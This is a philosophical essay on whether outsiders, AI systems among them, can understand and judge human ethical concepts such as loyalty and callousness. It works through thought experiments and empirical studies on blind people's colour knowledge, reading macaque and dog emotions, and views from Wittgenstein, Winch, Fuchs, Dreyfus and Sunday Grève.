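His example is an invented concept, "schmaboo". It resembles taboo, but it doesn't apply after dark, it covers only the activities of physically disabled people, and the penalty is death. An anthropologist studying a tribe that uses this concept can find it appalling and still learn it, because she can start from her own ideas about blame, what is reasonable, and what conduct is completely unacceptable. She pretends for a while to be a member of the tribe, imagines what she would do in their place, and compares that with what they actually do.

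Kirchin doubts that anyone could understand another society if their only evaluative concepts were bare approval and disapproval, with the rest being concepts like left, right, table and chair. If he is right, a judge needs plenty of practice at evaluating things but hardly any sympathy with the particular outlook she is studying.

Kirchin's anthropologist is human, so she already has much in common with the tribe when she arrives. The naturalist who visited Marta's village has less in common with the villagers. Her kind live alone and may have nothing very close to loyalty. If they despise anyone who abandons a long task when it gets difficult, she could begin by thinking of loyalty as sticking to a person as one sticks to a task. This would help her understand a woman who visits her friend in hospital every week for a year. It would help her less with a friend who forgives, or who changes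 her mind about what she wants, because tasks do neither. The naturalist would have to notice where the comparison failed and correct it, and what she already cared about would affect how quickly she did so.

### The Catholic expert

Legal philosophers have studied people who state what a rule requires without accepting it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines someone observing traffic lights from an *external point of view*. If the observer records only regularities of behaviour, he treats a red light as a sign that cars will probably stop. Drivers, who take the *internal point of view*, treat it as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising anyone who doesn't. Hart also allows for a better-informed observer who doesn't accept the rule himself but reports that the drivers do.

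That observer's report is still about the drivers. "They think that one must stop" can be true even if they have misread their own traffic code. Hart's former student Joseph Raz described another kind of statement, the *detached statement*, which is about what people ought to do but doesn't commit the speaker to the norms. For example, a meat-eater at a dinner party can tell her vegetarian friend, "You shouldn't eat that, it has meat in it." She is speaking from the standpoint of norms she doesn't accept, since she doesn't think that meat is a reason to avoid the dish. She also isn't describing her friend's opinions, since he may think the dish is fine to eat.

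In *The Authority of Law* (1979), Raz gives the example of an Orthodox Jew who doesn't know his religion's law well and asks for advice from a friend, a Catholic who is an expert in rabbinical law. The friend tells him what he should do, and both understand that the friend is speaking from the standpoint of Jewish law and doesn't think the law binds anyone.

Suppose the man has stirred a hot beef stew with a spoon he uses for milk. The expert asks whether the spoon touched hot milk in the past day and how much stew there is compared with the part of the spoon that went in, then says whether the family may eat it. A believer who knew as much law would ask the same questions and give the same answer, while one who knew less might get it wrong. The expert can also correct the whole congregation if it has the rule wrong, which someone who only reported its opinions couldn't do.

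It is less clear that a nonbelieving expert would do as well when the law leaves more to judgment. In some disputed questions, rabbis allow the more lenient answer if the stricter one would cause a serious loss, and what counts as serious depends partly on the household. The expert has to understand why the tradition takes some losses into account but not others. If he sees the law as a set of arbitrary obstacles, he may look for loopholes that a believer would think miss the point. He might also be less careful, because nothing sacred is at stake for him. He can guard against these risks, and a believer who is terrified of breaking the law may make the opposite mistake of being too strict with everybody else.

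Observant Jews often treat a rabbi's answer to their question as a binding ruling. They wouldn't treat the Catholic expert's answer that way, even if it were word for word the same, because he lacks the authority. He may still know exactly what the right ruling would be.

Raz's example gives weaker support for an outsider's competence in ethics than in law. Much of rabbinical law is written down in detail, whereas nobody has written down what loyalty requires, and McDowell would say that nobody could. Raz's expert also needn't ask whether Jewish law is right. On Foot's view, a judge of human beings can't take the local norms as given in this way, because the callous son falls short of a standard that applies to him whatever his neighbours think.

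### Karim's vote

A string quartet has played together for twenty years. Vera, the cellist, once asked her friend Karim, the violist, to vote her out if she ever became too bad to perform. She trusted nobody else to be honest. Now her hand has started to shake. Karim tells her in private that she has reached that point, and then votes with the two violinists to replace her. Three judges consider whether he was disloyal.

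- Ana values loyalty and tries to live by it.
- Bruno thinks that people should treat everyone alike, and that loyalty is a bias towards people one happens to know. But he is good at imagining how loyal people see things.
- Cleo has no idea why anyone values loyalty. She has a ledger of several thousand past cases, described without evaluative words and marked "loyal" or "disloyal", and she looks for the closest matches.

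Cleo is the first to diverge, and her answer is incorrect. Her ledger lists many people who sided with a majority against a friend and cost the friend her job. Nearly all of them are marked "disloyal", so she says Karim was disloyal too. Ana and Bruno both say he was loyal, because he did a painful thing that Vera had trusted him to do.

If Cleo's ledger recorded what friends had asked for in advance, and contained enough cases of this sort, she would get Karim right. But suppose it turns out that Karim had wanted for years to give Vera's place to his cousin, and was delighted that Vera's request gave him an excuse. Ana and Bruno change their minds as soon as they hear this. Cleo needs new entries about people who had their own reasons for doing what a friend asked. She can fill each gap after somebody has found it, but McDowell and his critics disagree about whether she could ever fill them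 all. Even if she could, she would be calling Karim disloyal because of how similar cases were marked, when the reason is that he used Vera's trust to get rid of her.

Ana and Bruno give the same verdicts on both versions for the same reasons, but they differ in motivation. Ana admires the honest Karim and hopes she would have the courage to do the same. Bruno calls him loyal the way a pacifist might call a general's plan brilliant. In Karim's place, Bruno would have thought only about the music. That would matter a lot to anyone choosing a friend, but it doesn't make Bruno a worse judge of loyalty.

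Bruno's low opinion of loyalty could still lead him into error. If he came to believe that loyal people just follow the rule "side with your friends", he would misunderstand their outlook and agree with Cleo about the vote. Ana is less likely to make this mistake because she knows from her own experience that loyalty is more complicated. But Bruno's mistake would be a failure of imagination, which he could correct by listening to people like Ana without coming to agree with them.

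Suppose that by the day of the vote Vera has changed her mind and begs Karim to let her play one more season. People who value loyalty would disagree about what he should do. Some would say he owes it to her to support what she wants now, and others that he owes it to her to do what she asked when she could think about it calmly. Ana has to make up her mind, because she may be in Karim's position one day. Bruno can state both sides very well, and may be tempted to stop there because nothing in his own life depends on the answer. He would fall short as a judge if he did, but he could go on to ask which answer fits better with what loyal people care about, and weigh their concerns as they would. If Karim were an old friend of Ana's, Bruno might well be the better judge, because Ana's loyalty would make it hard for her to find against Karim.

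The two differ most when people start to reconsider the concept itself. Suppose musicians have always thought it disloyal to vote against a friend, whatever the circumstances, and Karim's case makes them question this. Bruno can help by pointing out that the old rule prevents friends from trusting each other with requests like Vera's, and that such trust is a large part of why musicians value loyalty. Kirchin likewise thinks that outsiders can criticise a community's concepts, for instance by showing how much hurt those concepts cause.

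However, the concept changes only if the people who use it adopt the change. Moore quotes Williams's remark that in the past two centuries or less, modern societies have given up, lost hold of or drifted away from the concept of chastity. A historian with a disengaged grasp of the concept can explain how this happened. But it happened because people stopped caring about chastity, and a historian who had never cared about it played no part in that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people who lose a traditional conviction could instead keep the concept and find a new point for it. Whether they keep or abandon the concept depends on what they are prepared to live by.

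So Bruno can say which revision of loyalty best fits the concerns that musicians already have. Where those concerns don't settle the matter, Ana and the others have to decide what to care about, and Bruno can't do that for them. If Foot is right that loyalty has to serve human needs, they could still decide badly. Bruno could recognize a bad decision without ever having wanted to be loyal to anyone.

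## Understanding without the practice or the experience

Bruno doesn't value loyalty, but he has had friends, and some of them have probably let him down. He can draw on that when he imagines how Vera felt before the vote. Other judges have less to draw on. The naturalist who visited Marta's village had never made or relied on a promise, so she had never taken part in the practice she was judging. An AI system also lacks relevant experience, such as needing a lift to hospital.

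Sociologists and psychologists have tested how well people understand practices they don't take part in and experiences they have never had. None of the experiments described here required a moral verdict. But if people couldn't understand colour without seeing it, or physics without doing it, it would be surprising for an outsider who had never had a friend to understand loyalty.

### A sociologist among physicists

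Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, spent more than 30 years studying physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. He couldn't do their work, but he had talked with them for so long that he could follow their arguments and join in. Collins (2004) discusses this ability in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*. *Interactional expertise* is fluency in the language of a field, gained by talking with its practitioners. People who can also do the work have *contributory expertise*.

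In 2006 *Nature* reported a test of Collins's fluency. An expert on gravitational waves set seven questions, and Collins and a physicist each wrote answers. According to the OpenScience Project's *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?*, nine experts tried to tell which answers came from the real physicist. Rivelles (2006) quotes one of the questions, about whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from every direction. Answering it well requires knowing that a bar-shaped detector isn't. Reports disagree about how the nine voted, but *Faking it for physicists* (2006) describes the panel as fooled.

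The test involved one man, Collins, who answered seven questions after three decades of preparation. Orzel (2006) notes in *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro* that the questions were qualitative. A question that required a page of calculation would presumably have exposed him.

*Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a more general test, the imitation game. A judge who has a certain ability exchanges typed messages with two hidden people, one who also has it and one who pretends to. When colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, the judges couldn't tell them apart from people who had it, as Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) also reports. But the judges could identify people who were pretending to have perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison.

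Both groups of pretenders lacked the ability, so lacking it can't explain why only one group succeeded. Collins and colleagues point to how much of the relevant talk each group had heard. Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by people who talk about red jumpers and green lights, while most people without perfect pitch have hardly ever heard those who have it discuss what it is like.

This is encouraging for outsiders because much judging consists of talk. Collins and colleagues point out that scientists rely on interactional expertise when they review each other's papers or sit on committees with people from other fields. A reviewer can spot a bad argument about a detector she couldn't build.

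However, the imitation game tests whether someone sounds like an insider, and a person can sound like one and still be wrong. A colour-blind man might talk convincingly about green and then mistake a brown shirt for a green one. Judges who could hand the players some shirts would quickly catch him. An outsider who judges people from written accounts has the same advantage as the colour-blind man in the typed conversation, because whoever wrote the account has already looked at the situation and put the important parts into words.

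### Bananas, polar bears and elephants

The English philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person might repeat the sentence "marigolds are yellow" while believing that yellow was a texture. Marina Bedny's research group at Johns Hopkins University has tested this idea on adults born blind.

*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people. In the first of its three experiments, described in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021), participants named a common colour for each of 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. Participants also estimated how likely two objects of the same type were to share a colour. The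 groups agreed on this, and both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match but were less sure about two books.

The second experiment asked about objects on an imaginary island, such as green gems that the islanders used for power. The participants had never heard of these gems, so they couldn't have been repeating memorised facts. The two groups again made similar predictions. In the third experiment, participants explained why things have the colours they do. About half of each group attributed the colours of things like stop signs to convention, and about a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see.

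Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) mentions a blind participant who said polar bears were black, because black would absorb heat and keep them warm. The explanation is sensible, but polar bears look white. A judge of people could likewise give good reasons for a verdict that rests on a false belief about how people behave, so good explanations aren't enough to show that a judge is competent.

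An earlier study helps explain such mistakes. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals in Braille or print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. The correlation between the two groups' sortings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

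Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red. If blind participants had relied on remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour, but they did not. Colour was easier to describe than shape, since sighted participants could label a pile of white animals in one word, but their labels for shapes were long and inconsistent.

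The errors fit this explanation. Thirty per cent of the blind participants said that elephants have fur, and half said that hippos do, as one would expect of mammals. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differed most in shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

Sometimes, though, inference worked better than looking. Fifty-five per cent of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, compared with 20 per cent of the sighted, most of whom said skin. Sharks do have scales, but the scales are too fine to see easily. So a person who lacks an experience can be right when she disagrees with people who have it.

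A judge of human beings could make similar inferences. Suppose it knows that people usually grieve when a parent dies, and hears that a woman laughed at her father's funeral. It might conclude that she is callous, just as some participants inferred that elephants have fur. But perhaps her brother had just repeated the joke her father told every Christmas. People who have been to a few funerals know that mourners laugh, but they may never think to mention it to an outsider, who could easily learn it if told.

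The averages also hide differences between individuals. On size, height, shape and texture, more than 30 per cent of the blind participants gave answers that Kim and colleagues couldn't distinguish from those of sighted people, but none did on colour. The group's mistakes about hippos therefore don't show that a blind person can't know what a hippo is like, though colour seems much harder to learn without sight.

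### A smile that isn't one

The blind participants learned about sight from members of their own species, who could answer questions about it, while people who try to read a monkey's face don't have that help.

Maréchal, Levy and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based human perception of facial expressions in Barbary macaques (Macaca sylvanus)*, showed 124 people 16 photographs of Barbary macaques, monkeys that tourists often meet in Morocco and Gibraltar. Four photographs each showed aggressive, distressed, friendly and neutral faces. Thirty-four participants were novices, 46 were novices who first studied six labelled photographs like those on a zoo sign, and 44 had worked with Barbary macaques for at least two months. The table gives the percentage of faces each group identified correctly.

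| Face | Novices | Novices shown labelled photographs | People who had worked with macaques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 39 | 48 | 78 |
| Distressed | 24 | 39 | 47 |
| Friendly | 23 | 33 | 36 |
| Neutral | 60 | 79 | 85 |

Maréchal and colleagues treat 50 per cent as the chance score, but this seems too high. For an aggressive, distressed or friendly face, two of the eight possible answers counted as correct, so random guessing would give about 25 per cent. By that measure, the novices were guessing about distressed and friendly faces, while the people with experience did better than chance on every expression. But even the experienced people called friendly faces distressed more often than friendly.

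Novices mistook a monkey's aggressive face for a friendly or neutral one 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for experienced people. Maréchal often heard tourists in Morocco say that a monkey was blowing them a kiss when it was threatening them. The tourists would blow a kiss back, and the monkey would usually attack them or leave. A tourist who then complained that the monkey had bitten him for no reason would be judging it unfairly, because he had misunderstood its threat.

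Likeness to humans can make these mistakes more tempting. A macaque that draws back its lips and shows its teeth seems to be smiling, but it is usually afraid or submitting to another animal. *Comparing emotion inferences from dogs (Canis familiaris), panins (Pan troglodytes/Pan paniscus)* (2022) found that people recognised emotions better in the faces of dogs than in those of chimpanzees and bonobos, although apes' faces are much more like ours. Familiarity probably explains this, but people tend to meet dogs at home and apes in zoos, and the study couldn't separate the effects of how often people see an animal and where they see it.

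The low scores for friendly faces don't show that outsiders can't understand macaques. A friendly macaque chatters its teeth rapidly, and a still photograph doesn't show the movement. Two months is also short compared with Mech's 13 summers among wolves. The results show how hard it is to learn what these faces mean from a zoo sign or a few months of work, but human specialists supplied the correct answers, relying on earlier research into when macaques make each face. If no outsider could know what the faces mean, Maréchal and colleagues would have had nothing to mark the participants against.

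### The dog and the vacuum cleaner

People know dogs much better than macaques, so they might expect to read dogs easily. Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne of Arizona State University tested this in two experiments, described in ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?* (2025). According to Science News' *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong*, Molinaro filmed her father showing a dog called Oliver things the dog liked and disliked. The researchers then edited some of the videos so that Oliver seemed to be reacting to something else.

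Viewers judged the emotions of Oliver, a dog, mostly by what was happening around him. Kinship's *People Are Not Really Great at Reading Dogs' Emotions, New Study Says* reports that they thought he was agitated when he seemed to be reacting to a vacuum cleaner, but joyful when the same reaction appeared with a leash. Wynne told the New York Times that there was "no evidence at all that people actually see the dog".

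The viewers had reason to think Oliver was happy. Dogs generally enjoy walks, and outside an edited video a dog that has just seen its leash is probably happy. But they applied a true generalisation about dogs to Oliver without checking whether it fitted him. They would make the same mistake with a real dog that was terrified of going outdoors.

A non-human judge could take the same shortcut with the son who stopped answering his sick father's calls, and assume he was callous without asking what he was thinking. Human judges do this too. If the father had used every call to demand money for drink, the judge would have missed the most important fact about the case.

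Molinaro and Wynne's first study used only one dog, so it is unclear how far the result applies to others. ASU News also suggests that people project human emotions onto their pets. In *Paw-spective shift*, Molinaro and Wynne (2025) tested the simplest form of this idea, that people see their own mood in the dog. They showed 300 students pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures, then nine clips of three dogs with the backgrounds removed. The pictures changed the students' moods but not their ratings of the dogs. In a second experiment, the pictures were of dogs, and students who had seen the positive ones rated the dogs in the videos as sadder, the opposite of what Molinaro and Wynne had predicted. So a judge doesn't simply see her own mood in the animal she is judging, though other things she has just seen can still affect her verdict.

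### Missing one part of human life, or all of it

Collins couldn't do gravitational-wave physics, but he had worked with colleagues, defended his own research and waited for results. The colour-blind people in the imitation game could see shapes and some colours. Everyone in these studies lived a human life and lacked only one part of it, and they could use their other experience to fill the gap.

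A later experiment by Bedny's group shows how they do this. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects would have. On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. Both groups expected a fairy-tale book to have more colours than an instruction manual. A sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful. A blind participant, who had never seen a picture book but had been a child, said that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

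A judge that has also never been a child would have to learn about both children and colours from other people's words. Hauptman and colleagues gave the same task to a version of GPT-4, a language model, that had learned only from text. Its estimates had an average correlation of about 0.5 with those of individual participants, blind or sighted, so it agreed with people less closely than they agreed with each other. The result is respectable, but it concerns only the colours of objects. The success of people who lack only sight doesn't show that a judge lacking all human experience would do as well on other questions, because understanding might survive the lack of any one kind of experience but not the lack of all of them.

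Collins thinks that a language depends on the sort of bodies its speakers have, but that an individual in the community can learn it without having such a body. If everyone had always been blind, nobody would have needed the word "red". Since most people can see, a blind child can learn the word from them. Similarly, human beings might need friends and fathers to develop words like "loyal" and "callous", but an outsider could learn those words without having either.

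But Collins describes an individual *within* the community, and a blind child belongs to it in many other ways. Her parents correct her when she says something odd about colours, and she shares most of what they care about. We can't tell from the colour experiments how much more she could lack before the words stopped making sense to her.

No human has ever lived as a macaque, but people who study macaques can still recognise a threat. It helps that they have faces and bodies and have felt fear themselves, and that they can check their interpretations against what the monkey does next. If a monkey makes a face and then bites, the face was probably a threat. A judgment that a son was callous is harder to check, because what he does next wouldn't settle the question as clearly.

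An AI system can draw on far more testimony about human life than macaques could give researchers about theirs. But it has less in common with humans than a blind person has with a sighted one, and probably less than a primatologist has with a monkey. GPT-4 was the only AI judge in these experiments, and it was asked to estimate numbers of colours, not to decide whether anyone was callous.

The experiments count against the claim that nobody can understand a practice or an experience without having had it. Someone who says that an AI system can't judge the son because it never had a father therefore needs to explain what having a father teaches that other people's accounts leave out. The mistakes about elephants suggest a partial answer, which is that people seldom think to describe the exceptions. If so, an outsider might explain very well why sons should visit their sick fathers, but be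 much less reliable about a son who stays away because his father can't bear to be seen ill.

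## Whether a judge must share human life

A blind participant who thought that hippos have fur was missing a fact that any sighted friend could have told her. Some philosophers think that outsiders to human life have a worse problem. They hold that human words get their meaning from the way human beings live, so a judge that doesn't live that way can't fully understand "callous" or "loyal", however many facts it collects. This view requires participation in the third sense, living the kind of life to which the standard belongs. Most versions draw on the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Philosophical Investigations* appeared in 1953.

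### Going on in the same way

Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who trains a pupil to add 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way.

The teacher can't refute the pupil by pointing to his earlier answers, because they fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000, then add 4". She can give him a further rule, such as "take the same step every time", but he thinks he has been doing that. He may also interpret any further explanation in his own way.

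Few teachers meet this pupil, whom Wittgenstein compares to someone who naturally responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist. Most people look where the finger points without needing a rule. Explanations of rules have to stop somewhere, but people can still follow rules together because they react to the same training in much the same way. The same problem underlies McDowell's argument about loyalty. It isn't peculiar to thick concepts, since it also arises for "add 2", which evaluates nothing.

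Wittgenstein uses *form of life* for the shared activities and reactions in which language has its meaning. Thompson's "life form" means something different, since even an oak has one, and oaks don't give orders, tell jokes or thank each other. Wittgenstein says that human beings' agreement in the language they use is "agreement not in opinions, but rather in form of life". Two neighbours can argue about whether the son was callous because they already agree what a phone call is, that illness is bad, and that a son's silence is different from a stranger's.

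Hope is one of Wittgenstein's examples, which Sunday Grève (2023) discusses at length in *Artificial Forms of Life*. A man sits in his room hoping that someone will come and bring him money. If we could cut one minute out of this and set it in a world without money or visitors, what happened in that minute wouldn't be hope. Similarly, people say that a dog is afraid its master will beat it, but not that it is afraid he will beat it tomorrow. Wittgenstein says that the word "hope" refers to "a phenomenon of human life". Callousness seems similar, since whether a man is callous in not picking up the phone depends on what came before and after.

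These examples suggest that a rule needs a community whose members mostly continue it in the same way, but not that every competent member must have the right reactions naturally. The pupil who goes wrong after 1,000 could learn to write 1,002, even if it always struck him as perverse. He might go wrong again at 2,000, and no number of correct answers rules that out. But teachers have seen only a finite number of answers from their ordinary pupils too. They expect those pupils to continue correctly partly because the children have bodies and upbringings like their own. People can't assume this similarity in an AI system, so they have to rely more on its record with difficult cases. That is a good reason to be wary of its verdicts on new kinds of case, but it doesn't prove that they will be wrong.

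### Winch on the Azande

Wittgenstein also remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Many readers have thought that the British philosopher Peter Winch, who applied Wittgenstein's ideas to the study of societies, held a similar view about foreign cultures. Sharrock (2009), in *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality*, argues that they misread Winch.

Winch's essay *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964) is about the Azande, an African people who consulted oracles to find out who had bewitched them. Winch relied on a book by the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard, who had lived among them. Evans-Pritchard learned which rattle went with which ritual, when people accused each other of witchcraft, and how the oracle identified witches. He wondered why such intelligent people didn't notice that their magic often failed, and decided that they had a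 second set of beliefs that explained the failures away.

Winch thought Evans-Pritchard had created this puzzle himself by assuming that the oracle's answers did the same job as a scientist's hypotheses. Evans-Pritchard's own descriptions showed that the Azande didn't treat the answers as predictions to be tested. Winch also thought Evans-Pritchard had exaggerated the place of scientific hypotheses in his own society, where people also pray and treasure wedding rings. A widow who loses her ring may not want an identical one, and people don't take this to mean that she has a false belief about what the ring is made of.

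Sharrock points out that if Winch had believed only members can understand a society, it would have been odd for him to correct someone who had first-hand experience of the Azande when he had none. If his correction was right, living among the Azande hadn't prevented the mistake, and a person could find it from the facts in a book. Winch did think there were limits. He said that the Azande hold beliefs we can't possibly share, and that their practices are "peculiarly difficult for us to comprehend". But he didn't have to think them impossible to understand, and he saw comparable difficulties between members of the same culture.

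Winch's example is weaker support for a non-human judge, because he made Azande magic more intelligible by comparing it with things his human readers already did. He ended the essay by suggesting that birth, death and sexual relations matter in every human society, which gives an outsider somewhere to start. An AI system knows about customs such as wearing a wedding ring only from what people have written, and it will not lose a spouse itself.

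### Fuchs's argument from the living body

The German psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs thinks that this difference is decisive. Fuchs (2022), in *Understanding Sophia?*, takes his title from a humanoid robot that makes eye contact and jokes about the English weather. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand someone, one has to share a form of life with them.
2. Only a living body, with needs and feelings and a death ahead of it, can share a form of life with human beings.
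3. Machines are not living bodies.
4. So machines can't understand people, and people can't understand machines.

Fuchs uses "understanding" to mean understanding *someone*, as opposed to following an instruction manual. To understand a friend who says "give me the hammer, please", the listener has to know what hammers are, see what he wants, and be aware that he is speaking to her. Fuchs adds that she feels a sense of familiarity, of having understood, and that handing over the hammer is merely the consequence of understanding.

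For premise 1, he argues that people take it for granted from the start that others have minds, rather than working it out from evidence. They do so because they share such things as being born, needing food and warmth, sleeping, and having to die. For premise 2, he argues that feelings come from the body's effort to keep itself alive. An animal gets hungry, for example, because it will die if it doesn't eat. Nothing could matter to a thing that had nothing to lose, so it couldn't feel anything. For premise 3, he contrasts organisms, which make and replace their own parts, with robots, which people assemble from finished parts. He says a robot has no metabolism, even though it recharges its battery, and that it can't die, although it can break.

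Fuchs allows the other party to be a member of another species if its expressions of emotion are similar enough to ours. The naturalist who visited Marta's village might therefore qualify, if she gets hungry and shows it in a way people can recognise. He excludes AI systems because they aren't alive, so even if he is right, he hasn't shown that a judge of human beings must be human.

Fuchs's conclusion is also about mutual understanding, which a judge doesn't always need. A historian can judge that a Roman governor was cruel, although the governor can't understand her. But she does need to know what the governor intended, and a judge of the callous son needs to know why he stopped answering the phone. So Fuchs could reply that judging a person's will requires at least that the judge understand the person.

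It is less clear that competent judgment requires the feeling of familiarity. The tourists who blew kisses at a threatening macaque presumably had that feeling, but they misread the animal. Fuchs grants that a suitable answer is normally a sufficient sign of understanding, but he denies that understanding consists in giving one. A judge that kept reaching the right verdicts for the right reasons would be competent even without the feeling. Fuchs could still deny that it understood anybody, but that lack of understanding would not be a reason to expect mistakes.

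In 2022 Fuchs said that AI systems failed at questions such as where Peter's nose is when Peter is in New York. Chatbots now answer that question easily, but he had already said that a system with enough training might answer such questions and would still only be simulating understanding. Chatbots' progress therefore doesn't refute his main argument, but for the same reason the argument doesn't predict which questions about people an AI system will get wrong.

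### Dreyfus on formalising human life

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument does predict mistakes. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that artificial intelligence would require a "formalization of the human form of life", that is, an account of it explicit enough for a computer to work with, and that this might well be impossible. The example of Wittgenstein's pupil shows why it looks hopeless, because any list of rules leaves open how to apply them. A program that relied on such a list should therefore go wrong in cases its programmers hadn't thought of.

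This was a strong objection when programmers wrote the rules by hand. But developers train a language model on examples, which is closer to how the teacher trains her pupil. The trained model is still a computer program, and so in a sense a formal system, as a defender of Dreyfus can point out. But the pupil's problem concerned rules that someone has to interpret, and a language model doesn't consult a list of rules about callousness any more than a neighbour does. Most people use the word "callous" correctly without being able to state the rules they follow.

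Dreyfus also argued, in a 1967 article, that computers must have bodies in order to be intelligent. Training a computer on what people have written about being tired or ashamed doesn't answer this argument, because it doesn't give the computer a body. The argument brings back Fuchs's objection in a form that doesn't depend on whether anyone can formalise human life.

### Sunday Grève's reply

Sebastian Sunday Grève, a philosopher at Peking University, agrees with Fuchs and Dreyfus that having a human sort of mind requires sharing the human form of life, but he denies that only living things can share it. He calls the opposing view the "biological objection", which is that machines can't have a human sort of mind because such a mind requires being alive and machines aren't.

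Sunday Grève tries to answer this question without deciding whether machines could be alive. He reads Wittgenstein's "form of life" as a pattern of activity. Suppose a woman points at a blue vase. We can't tell from her finger whether she is pointing at its shape or its colour, and Wittgenstein thinks that no inner process settles it either. It depends on what happened before and after, for instance whether she had been comparing paints. Such patterns come from the lives of living things, but Sunday Grève sees no reason why other things couldn't display them, just as a piano can play a tune that people first sang.

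He finds support in Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it sees or is conscious. A thing might resemble a living human being without being alive. But its movements have to belong to the wider pattern, because if moving in the right way were enough, a skilled puppeteer could give a puppet a mind.

The second step is a story in which humanoid robots and human beings have always lived together in roughly equal numbers, and for thousands of years nobody could tell them apart. The robots eat, digest, grow up and have children. Perhaps their bodies differ from human ones only in the central nervous system, and nobody has ever seen a brain. Then someone discovers that half the population has a silicon brain.

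Sunday Grève argues that neither half would have good reason to say the other had never really been intelligent or sentient. Their words "human", "intelligent" and "alive" had developed as names for what both groups shared. The American philosopher John Searle would say people in the story had been under an illusion. He thought if we found no brain inside a lifelike robot, we should conclude that it was an "ingenious mechanical dummy".

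In reply, Sunday Grève says that our own psychological words developed in the same way as theirs, since people talked about hope and pain long before they knew much about brains. He asks us to imagine that a best friend's head pops open over dinner, revealing only wires, and the friend calmly explains the situation. He thinks few people would conclude that their friend had never been conscious, and he suspects that reluctance to credit machines with minds is mostly a bias in favour of our own kind, like racism and sexism. He concludes that if we couldn't tell humanoids from human beings without opening their heads, we would have every reason to think that they shared our form of life.

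### Jade and fool's gold

In Sunday Grève's story, the word "human" works like the word "jade". For centuries people used "jade" for two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite, and they went on calling both of them jade after a French mineralogist told them apart in the nineteenth century.

But people have only ever met one of Sunday Grève's two groups, so gold may be a better comparison. People had a word for gold long before they knew any chemistry, and pyrite, or fool's gold, isn't gold even though it has deceived many prospectors. Sunday Grève grants that our psychological words have probably only ever referred to beings with brains, and replies that they could still apply to newly discovered beings. He is right, but this doesn't show that they would apply to the humanoids. The humanoids are hungry if "hungry" refers to a pattern of activity, but if it refers to a condition of a living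 body that usually leads to that activity, they only act as if they were.

Sunday Grève needs the first reading and Fuchs needs the second, but neither proves the reading they need. The story about the humanoids won't persuade someone who already thinks that hunger is a state of an organism. Fuchs comes close to making premise 3 true by definition, because he says that if people created the conditions for something to organise itself and live, it would no longer be artificial. That leaves open whether people could deliberately make a living thing that could judge them. Fuchs mentions a proposal for robots that would have to regulate their own inner condition, somewhat as animals do, but notes that even its proposers doubt whether this would produce real feeling.

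Even if Sunday Grève's argument succeeds, it offers little support for existing AI systems. His humanoids have to sweat, sleep, get drunk and go through puberty, and their memories have to be as limited as ours. He accepts that a superhuman robot would not qualify. He also thinks that the human form of life is so unified that no known animal shares any part of it. Wittgenstein said that a dog trained to howl when nothing hurt still wouldn't really be pretending, because the right surroundings would be missing. By this reasoning, a chatbot that writes consoling messages to a widow isn't doing quite the same thing as her sister does when she writes them.

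However, Sunday Grève asks what it takes to have a human sort of mind, and a judge may not need one. If dogs share no part of our form of life, we presumably share no part of theirs, yet vets can still tell a frightened dog from a sick one. Similarly, a judge that cannot hope as people do might still see that a man was foolish to hope his brother would repay him when the brother had already failed to repay three loans.

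### Taking part on unequal terms

A chatbot has no human body, but it does converse with people. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models take part in human exchanges on unequal terms, because only people decide whether a model's output is correct, only people answer for the consequences when somebody acts on it, and the output has no standing in the exchange until a person takes it up. For example, a passenger who is promised a refund by an airline's chatbot has to get it from the airline.

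Fenoglio bases this on the work of the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who compares conversation to a game in which speakers keep score of what each person has committed herself to and what she is entitled to say. A neighbour who calls the son callous commits herself to giving reasons, and if she made the story up, other people will stop taking her word. On Fenoglio's account, a model can supply moves in this game, but only humans keep score.

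He says that this wouldn't change if models became more capable, because they would still lack a position among people who hold each other to account. No test of behaviour could show that a model had this position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a model that position.

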